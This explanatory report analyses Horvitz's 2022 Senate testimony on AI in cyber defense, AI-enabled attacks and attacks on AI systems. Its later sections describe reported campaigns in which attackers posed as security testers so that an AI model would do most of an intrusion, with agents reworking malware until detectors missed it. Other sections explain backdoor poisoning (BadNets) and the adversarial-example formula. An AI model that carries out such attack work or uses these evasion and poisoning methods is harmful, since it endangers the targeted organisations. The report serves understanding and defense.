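# Eric Horvitz's 2022 Senate testimony on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity

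## What was the hearing, and what did Horvitz say AI could do for cyber defenders?

On 3 May 2022, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity before the US Senate Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity. Senators use such hearings to gather expert advice before they write laws and budgets, in this case for the Defense Department. They wanted to know how AI would change network defense, how attackers might use it, and what the department should do about both.

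Horvitz submitted a 15-page written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2022), on four topics: AI as a tool for defenders, AI as a tool for attackers, attacks on AI systems, and fabricated media in information campaigns. His prepared oral remarks covered only the first three. The Senate Armed Services Committee's stenographic transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), shows that fabricated video came up late in the session, when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about malign influence and Horvitz referred back to his written statement.

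### The hearing and its witnesses

Joe Manchin, then a Democrat from West Virginia, chaired the hearing, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican. It lasted less than an hour and a half. Manchin asked the witnesses for real-world examples and told them to bring the subject "down to our level", and Rounds wanted definitions simple enough for a kindergarten.

Russia had invaded Ukraine about ten weeks before the hearing, and the war came up repeatedly. In a report from the week before the hearing, Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian networks between 23 February and 8 April, which permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems in dozens of organizations. Manchin also raised two older attacks. In the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software.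 Manchin said they compromised thousands of networks but could exploit only a limited number by hand, and that with AI they might exploit every one. He also asked the witnesses how the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast, could have happened.

Two other witnesses testified with Horvitz. Andrew Moore ran Google's cloud AI business and had been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Andrew Lohn was a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. In *Andrew Lohn's Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, he stressed that he spoke from "an external vantage point".

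Horvitz had worked on AI since his doctorate at Stanford several decades earlier, and had been president of the field's main scholarly association. He had also served on the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), where he led the work on trustworthy and ethical AI. The commission advised Congress and the president on AI and defense and delivered its final report in March 2021. Moore was a fellow commissioner, so two of the three witnesses had helped write recommendations that the senators were weighing.

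Those two also worked for companies with something to sell. Microsoft sells security software and cloud computing, and the Defense Department was already a customer. In his opening remarks, Manchin cited the company's Defender product as a good example of commercial AI that benefits the department. Microsoft posted Horvitz's statement on its corporate blog the same day, as *Applications for artificial intelligence in Department of Defense cyber missions* (2022). Nearly all of his examples of successful defense came from Defender, so the testimony's evidence for AI-based defense is mostly a vendor's evidence about its own product. That doesn't make his account wrong, and a company that monitors so many computers does see things that a university researcher can't.

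The transcript probably attributes two passages to the wrong speaker. On pages 53–54, a proposal for a "digital Geneva Convention" protecting hospitals and pipelines from attack appears under Manchin's name, in the middle of his questioning. It reads like a witness's answer, and Lohn follows it with "I will add on just a little bit". The idea also came from Horvitz's employer, Microsoft. *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?*, in MIT Technology Review, credits it to Brad Smith, the company's president.

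In the other passage, on page 56, a speaker identified as Lohn says there is little evidence of adversaries using advanced AI in attacks. The phrasing is close to Horvitz's prepared remarks, and a page later Rounds says "Dr. Lohn?" as though Lohn had not yet answered. But the speaker goes on to discuss China's hacking competitions, which was Lohn's theme. The printed record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial intelligence applications to operations in cyberspace* (S. Hrg. 117-958, 2025), is worth checking before quoting either passage as Horvitz's.

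### How machine learning finds an attack

Horvitz defined artificial intelligence in writing as the part of computer science that develops ways to do tasks usually associated with human cognition, such as perception, reasoning, language and learning. Machine learning is the branch of AI that covers procedures for learning from data. Lohn told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that a person writes all the if-then rules in a normal program, while in machine learning the computer works them out from many examples.

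The contrast matters for defenders because hand-written rules only cover malware that someone has already examined. Horvitz cited a count by the AV-Test Institute, a testing laboratory, of more than 125 million new malware threats in 2021. Analysts can't write rules at that pace, but a program that generalizes from old malware might recognize new variants that no one has examined.

To help detect attacks, software on each computer reports which processes start and stop, which files are changed or renamed, and what the machine sends over the network. Horvitz told the senators that he wanted the Defense Department to build infrastructure that would gather such signals from many computers and train predictive models on them. Collecting several kinds of signals helps distinguish attacks from normal activity. A program that renames a few hundred files may be running a backup, but if it also started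 a minute ago and is now contacting an unfamiliar server, ransomware becomes a better explanation. Horvitz wrote that Defender uses a set of neural networks (layered statistical models that learn from examples) to combine such signals into one judgment about whether an attack is under way.

Other algorithms look for lateral movement, the spread of an intruder or malware from one machine to the next inside an organization. They estimate how likely a pattern of connections would be in innocent use. Horvitz conceded that this is difficult, since plenty of legitimate work looks like lateral movement. For example, an administrator who logs in to forty computers in a row to install an update leaves much the same trail as an intruder.

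Most alerts then go to human analysts. The model puts the likeliest and most dangerous ones at the top of the queue, and links alerts from different weeks that belong to one long campaign. A few alerts need an immediate response. If the system detects a sequence that usually means ransomware, it can cut the device off from the network automatically, much as a bank declines a suspicious card payment before investigating it. Engineers then send out an update to protect everyone else from the same attack.

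Horvitz was more guarded about using AI after a breach than about using it to block and detect attacks, for which he gave real examples. He called working out how the intruders got in and what they took "a promising and open area of research" for AI.

### GoldMax and the Lviv wiper

The first case dates from March 2021, when Defender blocked a file that analysts later confirmed as a new GoldMax variant that Defender had never encountered. GoldMax is a backdoor that lets an outsider send commands to an infected machine, and it survives there by posing as a scheduled task of ordinary systems management software. The group behind GoldMax had carried out the SolarWinds operation.

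Microsoft caught the new GoldMax file by combining fuzzy hashing with deep learning. An ordinary hash, a digital fingerprint of a file, changes completely if a single character in the file changes, so it is excellent for recognizing exact copies but useless against an attacker who makes trivial edits. A fuzzy hash gives similar fingerprints to files that share most of their content. Microsoft engineers fed these fuzzy hashes into a deep learning model, which used ideas from language processing and computer vision and learned which patterns of similarity go with malicious files. The new GoldMax file matched nothing on any list, but it was similar enough to malicious files for the model to detect it.

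The second case was a March 2022 attack on a shipping company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. A Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Iridium, and others call Sandworm, deployed a wiper, malware that erases the data and programs on the computers it infects. Horvitz wrote that the first documented encounter with this wiper was on a machine running Defender with cloud protection turned on, and that machine learning models blocked it then.

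Horvitz seems to have told the same story aloud, without naming Lviv, when Senator Jacky Rosen asked how pattern recognition works in practice. He added that the malware "was related to a known piece of malware" from the same group, according to his answer to the Senate Armed Services Committee panel. Both of his cases therefore involve something related to what defenders already knew. They support his claim that AI can detect "attacks never seen before" if he meant new members of a known family, but not if he meant wholly new kinds of attack. Microsoft acknowledged this limit in the notes to a 2021 episode of its podcast *Security Unlocked*, which describe fuzzy hashes as no cure-all and as still having trouble with radically new malware.

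Another way to detect the unfamiliar is to learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Moore (2022), in *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, described Google doing this to find new threats and to spot insiders misusing their access. Because most unusual behavior in an office is harmless, this broad approach tends to produce false alarms.

The GoldMax and Lviv wiper examples are both Microsoft's accounts of its own successes. Fortune (2022) noted that the company's Ukraine report did not name specific targets, so an outsider would struggle to match the Lviv incident to anything in it. More basically, a success rate can't be calculated from two successes. Microsoft counted hundreds of Ukrainian systems where wipers and similar tools got through over roughly the same weeks. Horvitz did not say how many of those systems ran Defender or how many attacks it stopped on them, which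 would be far more informative than a single successful detection.

The Lviv case also involved blocking a file, not halting an infection that was already spreading, which is the harder task Horvitz described under lateral movement. The 2022 wipers may not have been much of a test of that anyway. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) contrasts them with NotPetya, the 2017 malware that spread between networks and out of the country, whereas the Russians were careful to confine the 2022 wipers to particular networks inside Ukraine.

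Horvitz reported that Microsoft 365 Defender, with help from AI, blocked more than 9.6 billion malware threats and 35.7 billion phishing and other malicious emails in 2021. These figures, the largest in the statement, also come without a count of the threats that got through or the harmless files and messages that Defender blocked by mistake, so they mostly measure how much malicious material people send.

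### Why false alarms dominate

A false positive is an alarm set off by harmless activity. Horvitz raised the problem several times and called the balance between catching attacks and raising false alarms the key challenge in detection. The problem is easy to underrate because a detector can sound nearly perfect even when almost all of its alarms are false.

In a hypothetical example, an organization records a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,990), so an analyst who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding an attack.

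The table keeps everything the same except the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.9 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9.9 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9.9 | about 50% |

At ten minutes per alert, the first row takes about 168 hours of work a day, or 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, as in the second row, reduces this to about 18 hours, or a little over two analysts. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% helps much less, because it catches only one extra attack every ten days and does not reduce the thousand false alarms.

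The same arithmetic shows why combining signals is attractive. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when two statistically independent warning signs appear together, each with the 99% and 0.1% rates above. Both would appear in only one harmless event in a million, or about one false alarm a day, and the system would still catch 98% of the attacks. Real warning signs are rarely independent. The administrator installing updates, for example, sets off several at once. The actual gain from combining signals is therefore smaller, and its size would have to be measured. Horvitz wrote that AI raises the rate of capture while reducing false positives, but his statement gave no rates for Defender.

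Horvitz cited a survey about work in security operations centers, where analysts watch for attacks on their organization. Trend Micro, another seller of security software, found in 2021 that 51% of the decision makers it surveyed thought their team was overwhelmed by the volume of alerts. They estimated that their teams lost 27% of their time to false positives.

False alarms do more harm when responses are automatic, because each one disconnects somebody's computer instead of wasting ten minutes of an analyst's day. A detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it acts. Horvitz suggested to Senator Mark Kelly that this threshold vary with the circumstances. During an attack, an organization might accept many frustrating shutdowns in exchange for protection, though it would not on a quiet day. This seems right, but someone then has to make the hard judgment of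 how dangerous the situation is.

### The people AI would not replace

Security teams faced too many alerts and had too few people to handle them. Horvitz cited a 2021 study by (ISC)², a professional body for security specialists, which estimated the global shortage at 2.72 million people. He also cited a US government projection that jobs in the field would grow by 33% between 2020 and 2030. Manchin, who had similar worries, had concluded that automation was "the only option that we have" because China has four times the population of the United States.

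Horvitz also wanted automation, but to free analysts to work on attacks that need expertise and imagination. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that the big gain would come from people and AI working together, and that defenders would need strong human teams "no matter how good our AI is". Moore agreed that the workforce would grow, but his estimates of the benefit varied. He wrote in his statement that AI let 5,000 people do the work of 50,000, and when Kelly asked about the next ten years, he said one person would do the work of 10,000.

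Lohn was less optimistic about the technology. He pointed out that spam filters and similar AI tools had protected users for years, and attackers had kept adapting to evade them. He also saw patching as the bottleneck. Defenders often have a fix for a software flaw before they make the flaw public, but companies are slow to install it because an update may break their systems or force them offline. He warned that the world could become more dangerous if AI finds flaws faster and nobody speeds up patching.

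### Is the cloud safer?

Slow patching was also Horvitz's main argument for the cloud. Senator Blackburn asked what Microsoft had learned from Hafnium, the company's name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into Exchange email servers in early 2021. The victims ran those servers on their own premises. "On-prem is not as secure as cloud," Horvitz replied, calling this the main lesson for the world. He argued that old software needs constant updates, which many small and medium-sized businesses have no IT staff to install, and that the big technology companies can handle them for everyone. Moore had already urged the Defense Department to build on "a secure cloud", adding that it need not be Google's.

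The argument is plausible, but it was also a sales pitch from both men. An attack in 2023 tested it severely. A Chinese group obtained a Microsoft signing key, the secret that the company's servers use to confirm a user's identity, and forged login credentials with it. The group used them to open mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. The mailboxes were in Exchange Online, the cloud version of the product that Hafnium had attacked. State Department analysts were the first to notice, through an alert rule they had written themselves. The rule used detailed activity logs that Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

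The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Smith told a House committee that June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised, and he described a company-wide program to put security first. The Board's recommendations were largely about making cloud services safer, and it did not advise anyone to go back to running their own servers.

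Customer-run servers continued to fail in the way Horvitz had described. In July 2025 attackers, including Chinese state groups, exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers operated themselves. The cloud version was not vulnerable. Microsoft's first patches had not fully fixed the flaws, so administrators who had installed them were still exposed, a problem Horvitz had not described.

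Horvitz's answer holds up fairly well for his example, a small business without an IT department, because such a business will miss updates and a large provider mostly won't. It holds up less well as the general rule he stated. Moving to the cloud replaces thousands of separate weak points with a few shared ones, so a thief with the right key can reach many customers at once. None of those customers can patch the fault, and some can't even see it. For the Defense Department, which has its own security staff and attracts the most capable attackers in the world, the quality of the particular provider, which in 2023 was Microsoft, matters more than the choice between cloud and on-premises.

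## What did he warn about AI-powered cyberattacks, and was he right?

Horvitz expected that attackers would also use AI to plan, carry out or scale cyberattacks, which he called offensive AI. But he wrote that there was "scarce information to date on the active use of AI in cyberattacks", and he made the same point in his spoken testimony. Attackers had stolen sensitive data about Americans and interfered in elections, but they had mostly operated their software manually.

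Horvitz predicted that AI-powered attacks would start with sophisticated actors, then spread quickly as attackers cooperated and sold one another their tools. He gave no dates or probabilities, so later events can show whether he was right about the direction and order, but not about the timing.

He said that information about AI-powered attacks was scarce, which is a weaker claim than saying that the attacks were rare. The recipient of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it, and malware rarely shows how its author made it. In 2022 hardly anyone could watch attackers use AI. That changed when attackers began using commercial chatbots and coding assistants, because the companies that run those services can examine the requests. Some of the later rise in reported cases is probably due to this increased visibility.

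### What offensive AI included

Horvitz's written list began with basic automation. Many strains of malware from the previous five years followed simple rules about when and how to act, such as checking the time zone to match local working hours. He classed these as "rudimentary forms of AI" and thought progress in AI made far stealthier and more adaptive malware plausible.

He then discussed attacks on authentication. Contestants at the 2018 DEF CON hacker convention had shown that a synthetic voice could fool a system that recognizes people by their voices. Researchers had also used AI and other advanced computing methods to guess passwords efficiently, make malware that evades detection, attack industrial control systems without arousing suspicion, and generate decoy traffic that hides the real attack.

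Horvitz gave phishing the most attention, warning that AI could tailor messages so closely to their recipients that even security-conscious people would fall for them. He also gave a rare example from real attackers, saying Microsoft had tracked groups that used AI to make convincing fake social media profiles as lures. He didn't name the groups or say how many there were.

Horvitz raised one further category only in the hearing room. While Manchin was worrying about pipelines and the power grid, Horvitz offered to "play red team for a bit", that is, to think like the attacker. He imagined an adversary using AI to plan a sequence of strikes across many systems at once, improve the plan, and carry it out.

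### Two phishing experiments

Horvitz supported his phishing warning with two studies. In the first, Seymour and Tully (2018), in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, built a program that picked out promising users of a social network, wrote each of them a short message on a topic from their own posts, and sent it at an hour when they were usually active. The links were harmless. (Their paper cites, as an example of machine learning for defense, a 1998 spam filter that Horvitz helped to design.)

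The program first sent 90 messages. Automated crawlers also open links, so Seymour and Tully could only estimate that people had clicked the links in 30–66% of the messages. Earlier studies of large phishing campaigns had found rates of 5–14%. Seymour and Tully then tested the program for two hours, without the timing feature, against one person who used ready-made messages aimed at a particular group.

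| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 129 | 819 |
| Clicks, at most | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks per target | 38% | 34% |

The person had a slightly higher click rate, but the program got more clicks overall because it reached more than six times as many people. Horvitz wrote that the study showed how AI could "significantly raise the probability" of a click. That is true compared with older mass campaigns, but in the only direct comparison with a human, the program's advantage was the number of people it reached.

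Horvitz cited a WIRED article about the second study, which came from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the article's main finding: the agency's team sent phishing emails to 200 colleagues, and more of them clicked on the AI's messages "by a significant margin".

The team's own slides are less clear-cut. Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Turing in a Box*, used a commercial personality-analysis service to profile each target from public information, then had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 write the email. The slides list 152 targets for the AI's first-round emails and 152 for the human-written ones, across three authorized exercises. The human emails did so poorly that the team left them out of the second round, in which the AI sent personalized messages to 17 people who had proved susceptible. The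 study therefore had no human-written emails for comparison in the round the team labeled spear phishing, the targeted kind that Horvitz was warning about.

Horvitz also wrote that a language model could craft such emails automatically. The slides describe GPT-3's first drafts as impressive but unreliable, and people had to select and edit them. One sample contained an invented link and a deadline in 2018.

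Experiments this small could show that AI phishing was possible and cheap, but not that AI wrote better lures than a skilled person. Later tests suggested that it didn't yet. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), which had only 112 participants, reported that 19–28% of recipients clicked on generic phishing emails, 30–44% on emails written by GPT, and 69–79% on emails that followed a manual expert method. Hoxhunt, a security training company, tested 53,127 users and also found that people wrote more effective phishing emails than AI, according to TechRepublic's *Humans are still better at creating phishing emails than AI*.

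Tailoring a message has meanwhile become much easier. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used Instagram posts from 200 people and found that commercial and open-source models needed only ten posts per person to write highly personalized emails. A good human writer could already deceive one person without AI, but could not tailor emails to thousands of strangers a day.

### Why attackers had managed without AI

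Lohn argued in his written testimony that attackers used little AI because ordinary scripts already automated most of an attack. One script scans a network for targets, another tries to break into them, and a third lists the files to steal or encrypt, so a person only has to manage the process.

He did see reasons for attackers to automate further, such as having too many victims to handle or struggling to communicate with a target over the internet. When Russian hackers first cut power in Ukraine in 2015, they took control of operators' mouse cursors and shut down parts of the grid by hand. A year later, their malware could automate some of those choices.

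Horvitz and Lohn disagreed more about terms than about facts. Horvitz considered rule-following malware a primitive kind of AI, while Lohn considered it automation that made AI unnecessary. Lohn shared Horvitz's worry about phishing, because machine-written text had become nearly as convincing as human writing. But he closed by saying he did not want to overstate AI's effect on cybersecurity, and operations were still "human-intensive" on both sides.

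### Could AI write the attack?

Senator Kelly asked how soon someone could give an AI system a list of requirements, hit a button and get powerful code for exploiting a flaw. Horvitz answered with the example of Copilot, a programming assistant that Microsoft was testing with a limited group of users. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that its language model, which had learned from large amounts of code, could produce both offensive and defensive security code. Microsoft had studied the system before its general release to reduce the risk from offensive code.

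Horvitz gave Kelly no date, but said that automated code-writing systems were "surprisingly real these days" and raised the question of how companies should offer them to the public. Kelly had asked Lohn a similar question earlier, and Lohn thought AI was "somewhat closer" to finding and exploiting flaws than it had been in 2020.

Experts had discussed the same problem at a March 2019 National Academies workshop, which Horvitz helped organize and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored. Horvitz cited the workshop as evidence of the need to prepare for more sophisticated attacks, but the discussion in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) was more tentative. David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University said that AI for finding and weaponizing new flaws was still at the stage of concepts and development. Kathleen Fisher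 of Tufts University expected automating such work to be difficult and to take years, though she said that success would be a "total game changer".

Fisher also cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could produce coherent text by purely statistical means, as a reason she might be wrong. It was a good clue, because the systems that eventually did this work were descendants of that kind of model.

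### From state hackers to lone criminals

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published the first detailed accounts of state hackers using language models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using the models for research, translation, and help with scripts and phishing text. The two companies had not yet found a significant attack that used the models.

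Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state group used Claude, the company's AI model, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators pretended to be security staff carrying out defensive tests. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

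Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes. The results still needed checking, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

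The group had developed little malware of its own and relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Lohn's description of an attack therefore still fitted quite well. The one large change was that AI had taken over most of the managing he had left to a person.

This way of working spread within a year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One case was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's later name for the group behind SolarWinds and GoldMax. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware until those products no longer detected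 it. Horvitz had warned about malware that evades detection, but he had cited only laboratory work. The case is also a problem for defenders who recognize new malware by its resemblance to old malware, since the attacker can now keep changing it with little effort.

Criminals came close to the attack that Manchin had feared, in which AI lets intruders exploit every network that a single compromise opens up. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one stretch of about 34 hours, the affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 organizations. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and new, so they show what attackers can do with AI but are little evidence of how often they do it.

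Microsoft, Horvitz's company, now describes the threat in similar terms. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* quotes Microsoft executives on attackers who use AI to deceive people, find flaws, move through networks and evade defenses. These uses cover much of his 2022 list. In spring 2026 Microsoft said that the barrier to sophisticated attacks had collapsed. It added that attacks now differed in their precision, speed and volume, but that the techniques had not fundamentally changed.

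### What he foresaw and what he missed

Horvitz was right that attackers would take up AI and that it would let them work faster and against more targets. He was also roughly right that state groups would come first and less sophisticated attackers would follow. State groups appeared in the 2024 reports and ran the first largely autonomous campaign, and less sophisticated attackers followed quickly. However, Anthropic had already caught a criminal using Claude for break-ins in mid-2025, a few months before it detected the Chinese campaign, though a person directed the criminal's operation much more closely.

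He was less accurate about how offensive AI would spread. He expected attackers to share and sell their own tools, and some of this happened. Anyone can now download a free framework for running AI-driven attacks. But the crucial component was a general-purpose model that a legitimate company sells to the public. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used such a model, sometimes with an access key stolen from a paying customer.

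Most of the methods on his written list were also separate tools for separate jobs, such as guessing passwords or imitating a voice, and a person would have had to choose and combine them. By late 2025, a single model could handle nearly every stage of an intrusion. At the 2019 workshop, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University had echoed Brumley in arguing that autonomy would matter more to cybersecurity than machine learning, and that prediction was closer to what happened.

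This was hard to foresee in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Horvitz came close. In the Copilot exchange he described a commercial product that could write attack code, and a few minutes later he imagined AI both planning and carrying out a complex attack, though he didn't connect the two. He also had in mind coordinated sabotage of infrastructure, while the 2025 and 2026 cases were espionage and extortion.

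### Lohn's warning about patches

Lohn had called patching the bottleneck, and he told Kelly that attacks already spread much faster than repairs. Once someone posts code that exploits a flaw, other hackers' toolkits may download it automatically, and those hackers can sometimes just "push a button and go". He therefore thought the biggest gains would come from speeding up defense.

Later reports suggest that attacks are developing as he feared. Microsoft warned in 2025 that attackers had begun to use generative AI to find flaws faster than people can patch them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. Anthropic's list of criminal methods for 2026 includes exploiting flaws whose fixes have just come out, before victims install them. Criminals did this before they had AI, but faster attacks leave companies less time to install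 the fixes.

Old and unusual systems are harder to defend. Lohn told the Senate Armed Services Committee panel that some legacy systems are very difficult to patch and might need more protection around them instead. Anthropic reports that AI makes obscure configurations easy to understand and exploit, so owners now have much less reason to hope that few attackers will bother to learn how their systems work.

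## How did he say AI systems themselves could be attacked?

An organization that uses an AI model to filter messages or catch malware also gives attackers another piece of software to attack. Horvitz wrote that organizations adding AI to their products often overlook this. He described attacks that use ordinary software weaknesses and attacks he called adversarial AI, which exploit the way a model learns from data or interprets it.

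### Ordinary weaknesses in the supply chain

Training an AI system is expensive, so most organizations build on a free software library, a public dataset and often a model that someone else has trained. An attacker who corrupts one of these can affect everyone who uses it.

Horvitz wrote that in 2021 a popular platform for building neural networks had 201 traditional vulnerabilities, some of which let an attacker run code on the machine. He didn't name the platform, but his footnote leads to a database entry for TensorFlow, a Google product. Andrew Moore of Google was testifying beside him. The number is less alarming than it sounds, because people usually record a vulnerability so that users can fix it, and a widely used open project gets more scrutiny than an obscure one.

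He also worried that someone could tamper with training data. Programmers keep source code under version control, which records every change and who made it. Datasets are rarely tracked this way, so if someone alters a few thousand records, the owner may have no way to find out.

Horvitz relied on research from New York University when he discussed downloaded models. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a repository that then hosted 39 trained models. A user can check a downloaded file by comparing its hash with the one its publisher lists. The researchers found 22 entries with no hash and one popular model whose file did not match its listed hash. The mismatch was probably an innocent oversight by the model's owner, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned it.

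The finding was narrower than Horvitz's summary, which said that most AI frameworks from the repository failed to check the integrity of models. The repository's standard download script did check hashes, so the exposed users were those who downloaded files by hand or picked a model that had no hash. His comparison with conventional software was still fair, since such checks had been routine there for more than a decade.

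Lohn raised a related worry with the Senate Armed Services Committee panel. Trustworthy organizations, including the other two witnesses' employers, supplied most models and datasets in 2022, but China was pushing to supply more. If it succeeded, the Defense Department might have to choose between the most capable systems and the most trustworthy ones. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest freely downloadable models, so anyone building on them already faces a similar choice.

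### Four kinds of adversarial AI

Horvitz divided adversarial AI into four classes:

- An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an AI system misreads it.
- **Data poisoning** corrupts the data a system learns from in order to change its behavior.
- **Model stealing** uncovers the design of the model inside a system.
- **Model inversion** reconstructs the private data that the model learned from.

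Stealing and inversion can leave the system working normally, so its owner may never notice them. Poisoning can be nearly as hard to spot. *BadNets* describes a network trained on photographs of American traffic signs, some of which had been doctored and mislabeled. The network read ordinary signs about as well as one trained on unaltered photographs, so it would have passed a normal test. But it read a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. A customer who adapts a corrupted model can inherit the flaw. When a similar network was retrained to read Swedish signs, its accuracy was about 75% on clean images but 62% on images with the sticker.

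Horvitz thought poisoning mattered to the military in particular. He cited Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at Lohn's center, who had found that Chinese officers described American defenses as vulnerable to it. They called data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services.

### How a panda becomes a gibbon

Horvitz cited the best-known adversarial example, a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network then classified it as a gibbon. The network had been 57.7% confident that the original was a panda and, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), was 99.3% confident that the altered version was a gibbon.

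The method fits in one line:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the numbers that the network learned in training. J measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how quickly J would rise if that pixel's value increased a little. The sign function reduces this to +1 if increasing the value makes the answer worse and −1 if decreasing it does. The size of the change is ε (epsilon). For the panda it was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

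Every pixel moves by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction does more harm. A much simpler model shows why this works. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "panda" and a negative one meaning "gibbon". If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. The table assumes that ε is 0.01, every weight has size 0.5, and the original total is +2.

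| Pixels | Shift from the attack | New total | Typical shift from random changes of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | +1.95 (panda) | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | −5 | −3 (gibbon) | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | −500 | −498 (gibbon) | 1.6 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, which is why the model still classifies a grainy photograph of a panda as a panda. The attacker's changes all push the result in the same direction. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design them to behave largely linearly because that makes them easier to train.

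Computing the gradient requires access to the model, but keeping the model secret offers limited protection because an image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data.

Horvitz also described an AI system that read a stop sign as a yield sign after researchers added dots too fine for people to see to an image of the sign. Someone attacking a real car would have to change the sign itself, and the change would have to keep working as the distance, angle and light varied.

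### Attacks that needed no mathematics

Some of Horvitz's other examples were far cruder. A group with alleged links to the Chinese government added random characters to the end of tweets about the Uyghurs, apparently so that Twitter's spam filter would treat each copy as a new message. Researchers at the security firm Skylight appended harmless code from a game to the WannaCry ransomware, and an antivirus program based on machine learning classified it as safe. In a medical study, rotating a scan of a skin lesion caused a recognition system to classify it as malignant.

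None of these attacks required a gradient. The tweets came from a real propaganda campaign, whereas the panda and the stop sign were laboratory demonstrations. The Skylight attack also complicates Horvitz's argument for using AI in cyber defense. The antivirus program, like the tools he had praised, recognized malware by its resemblance to known files, and the researchers evaded it by making ransomware resemble something harmless.

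### How unprepared were the defenders?

Horvitz wrote that protecting AI systems had been "largely an afterthought", and his main evidence was a Microsoft survey. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which does not match its results.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that adversarial AI "looks futuristic" and was mainly worried about phishing and ordinary malware.

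The sample was small, but it probably made the industry look better prepared than it was, because most of the organizations were large and worked in security-sensitive fields, and all had fairly mature machine learning programs. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a separate study of 72 practitioners that also found little awareness of the threats, because developers put functionality ahead of security.

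Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organization most. Ten chose poisoning, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose an attack on the supply chain. The researchers suspected that poisoning was well known because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016.

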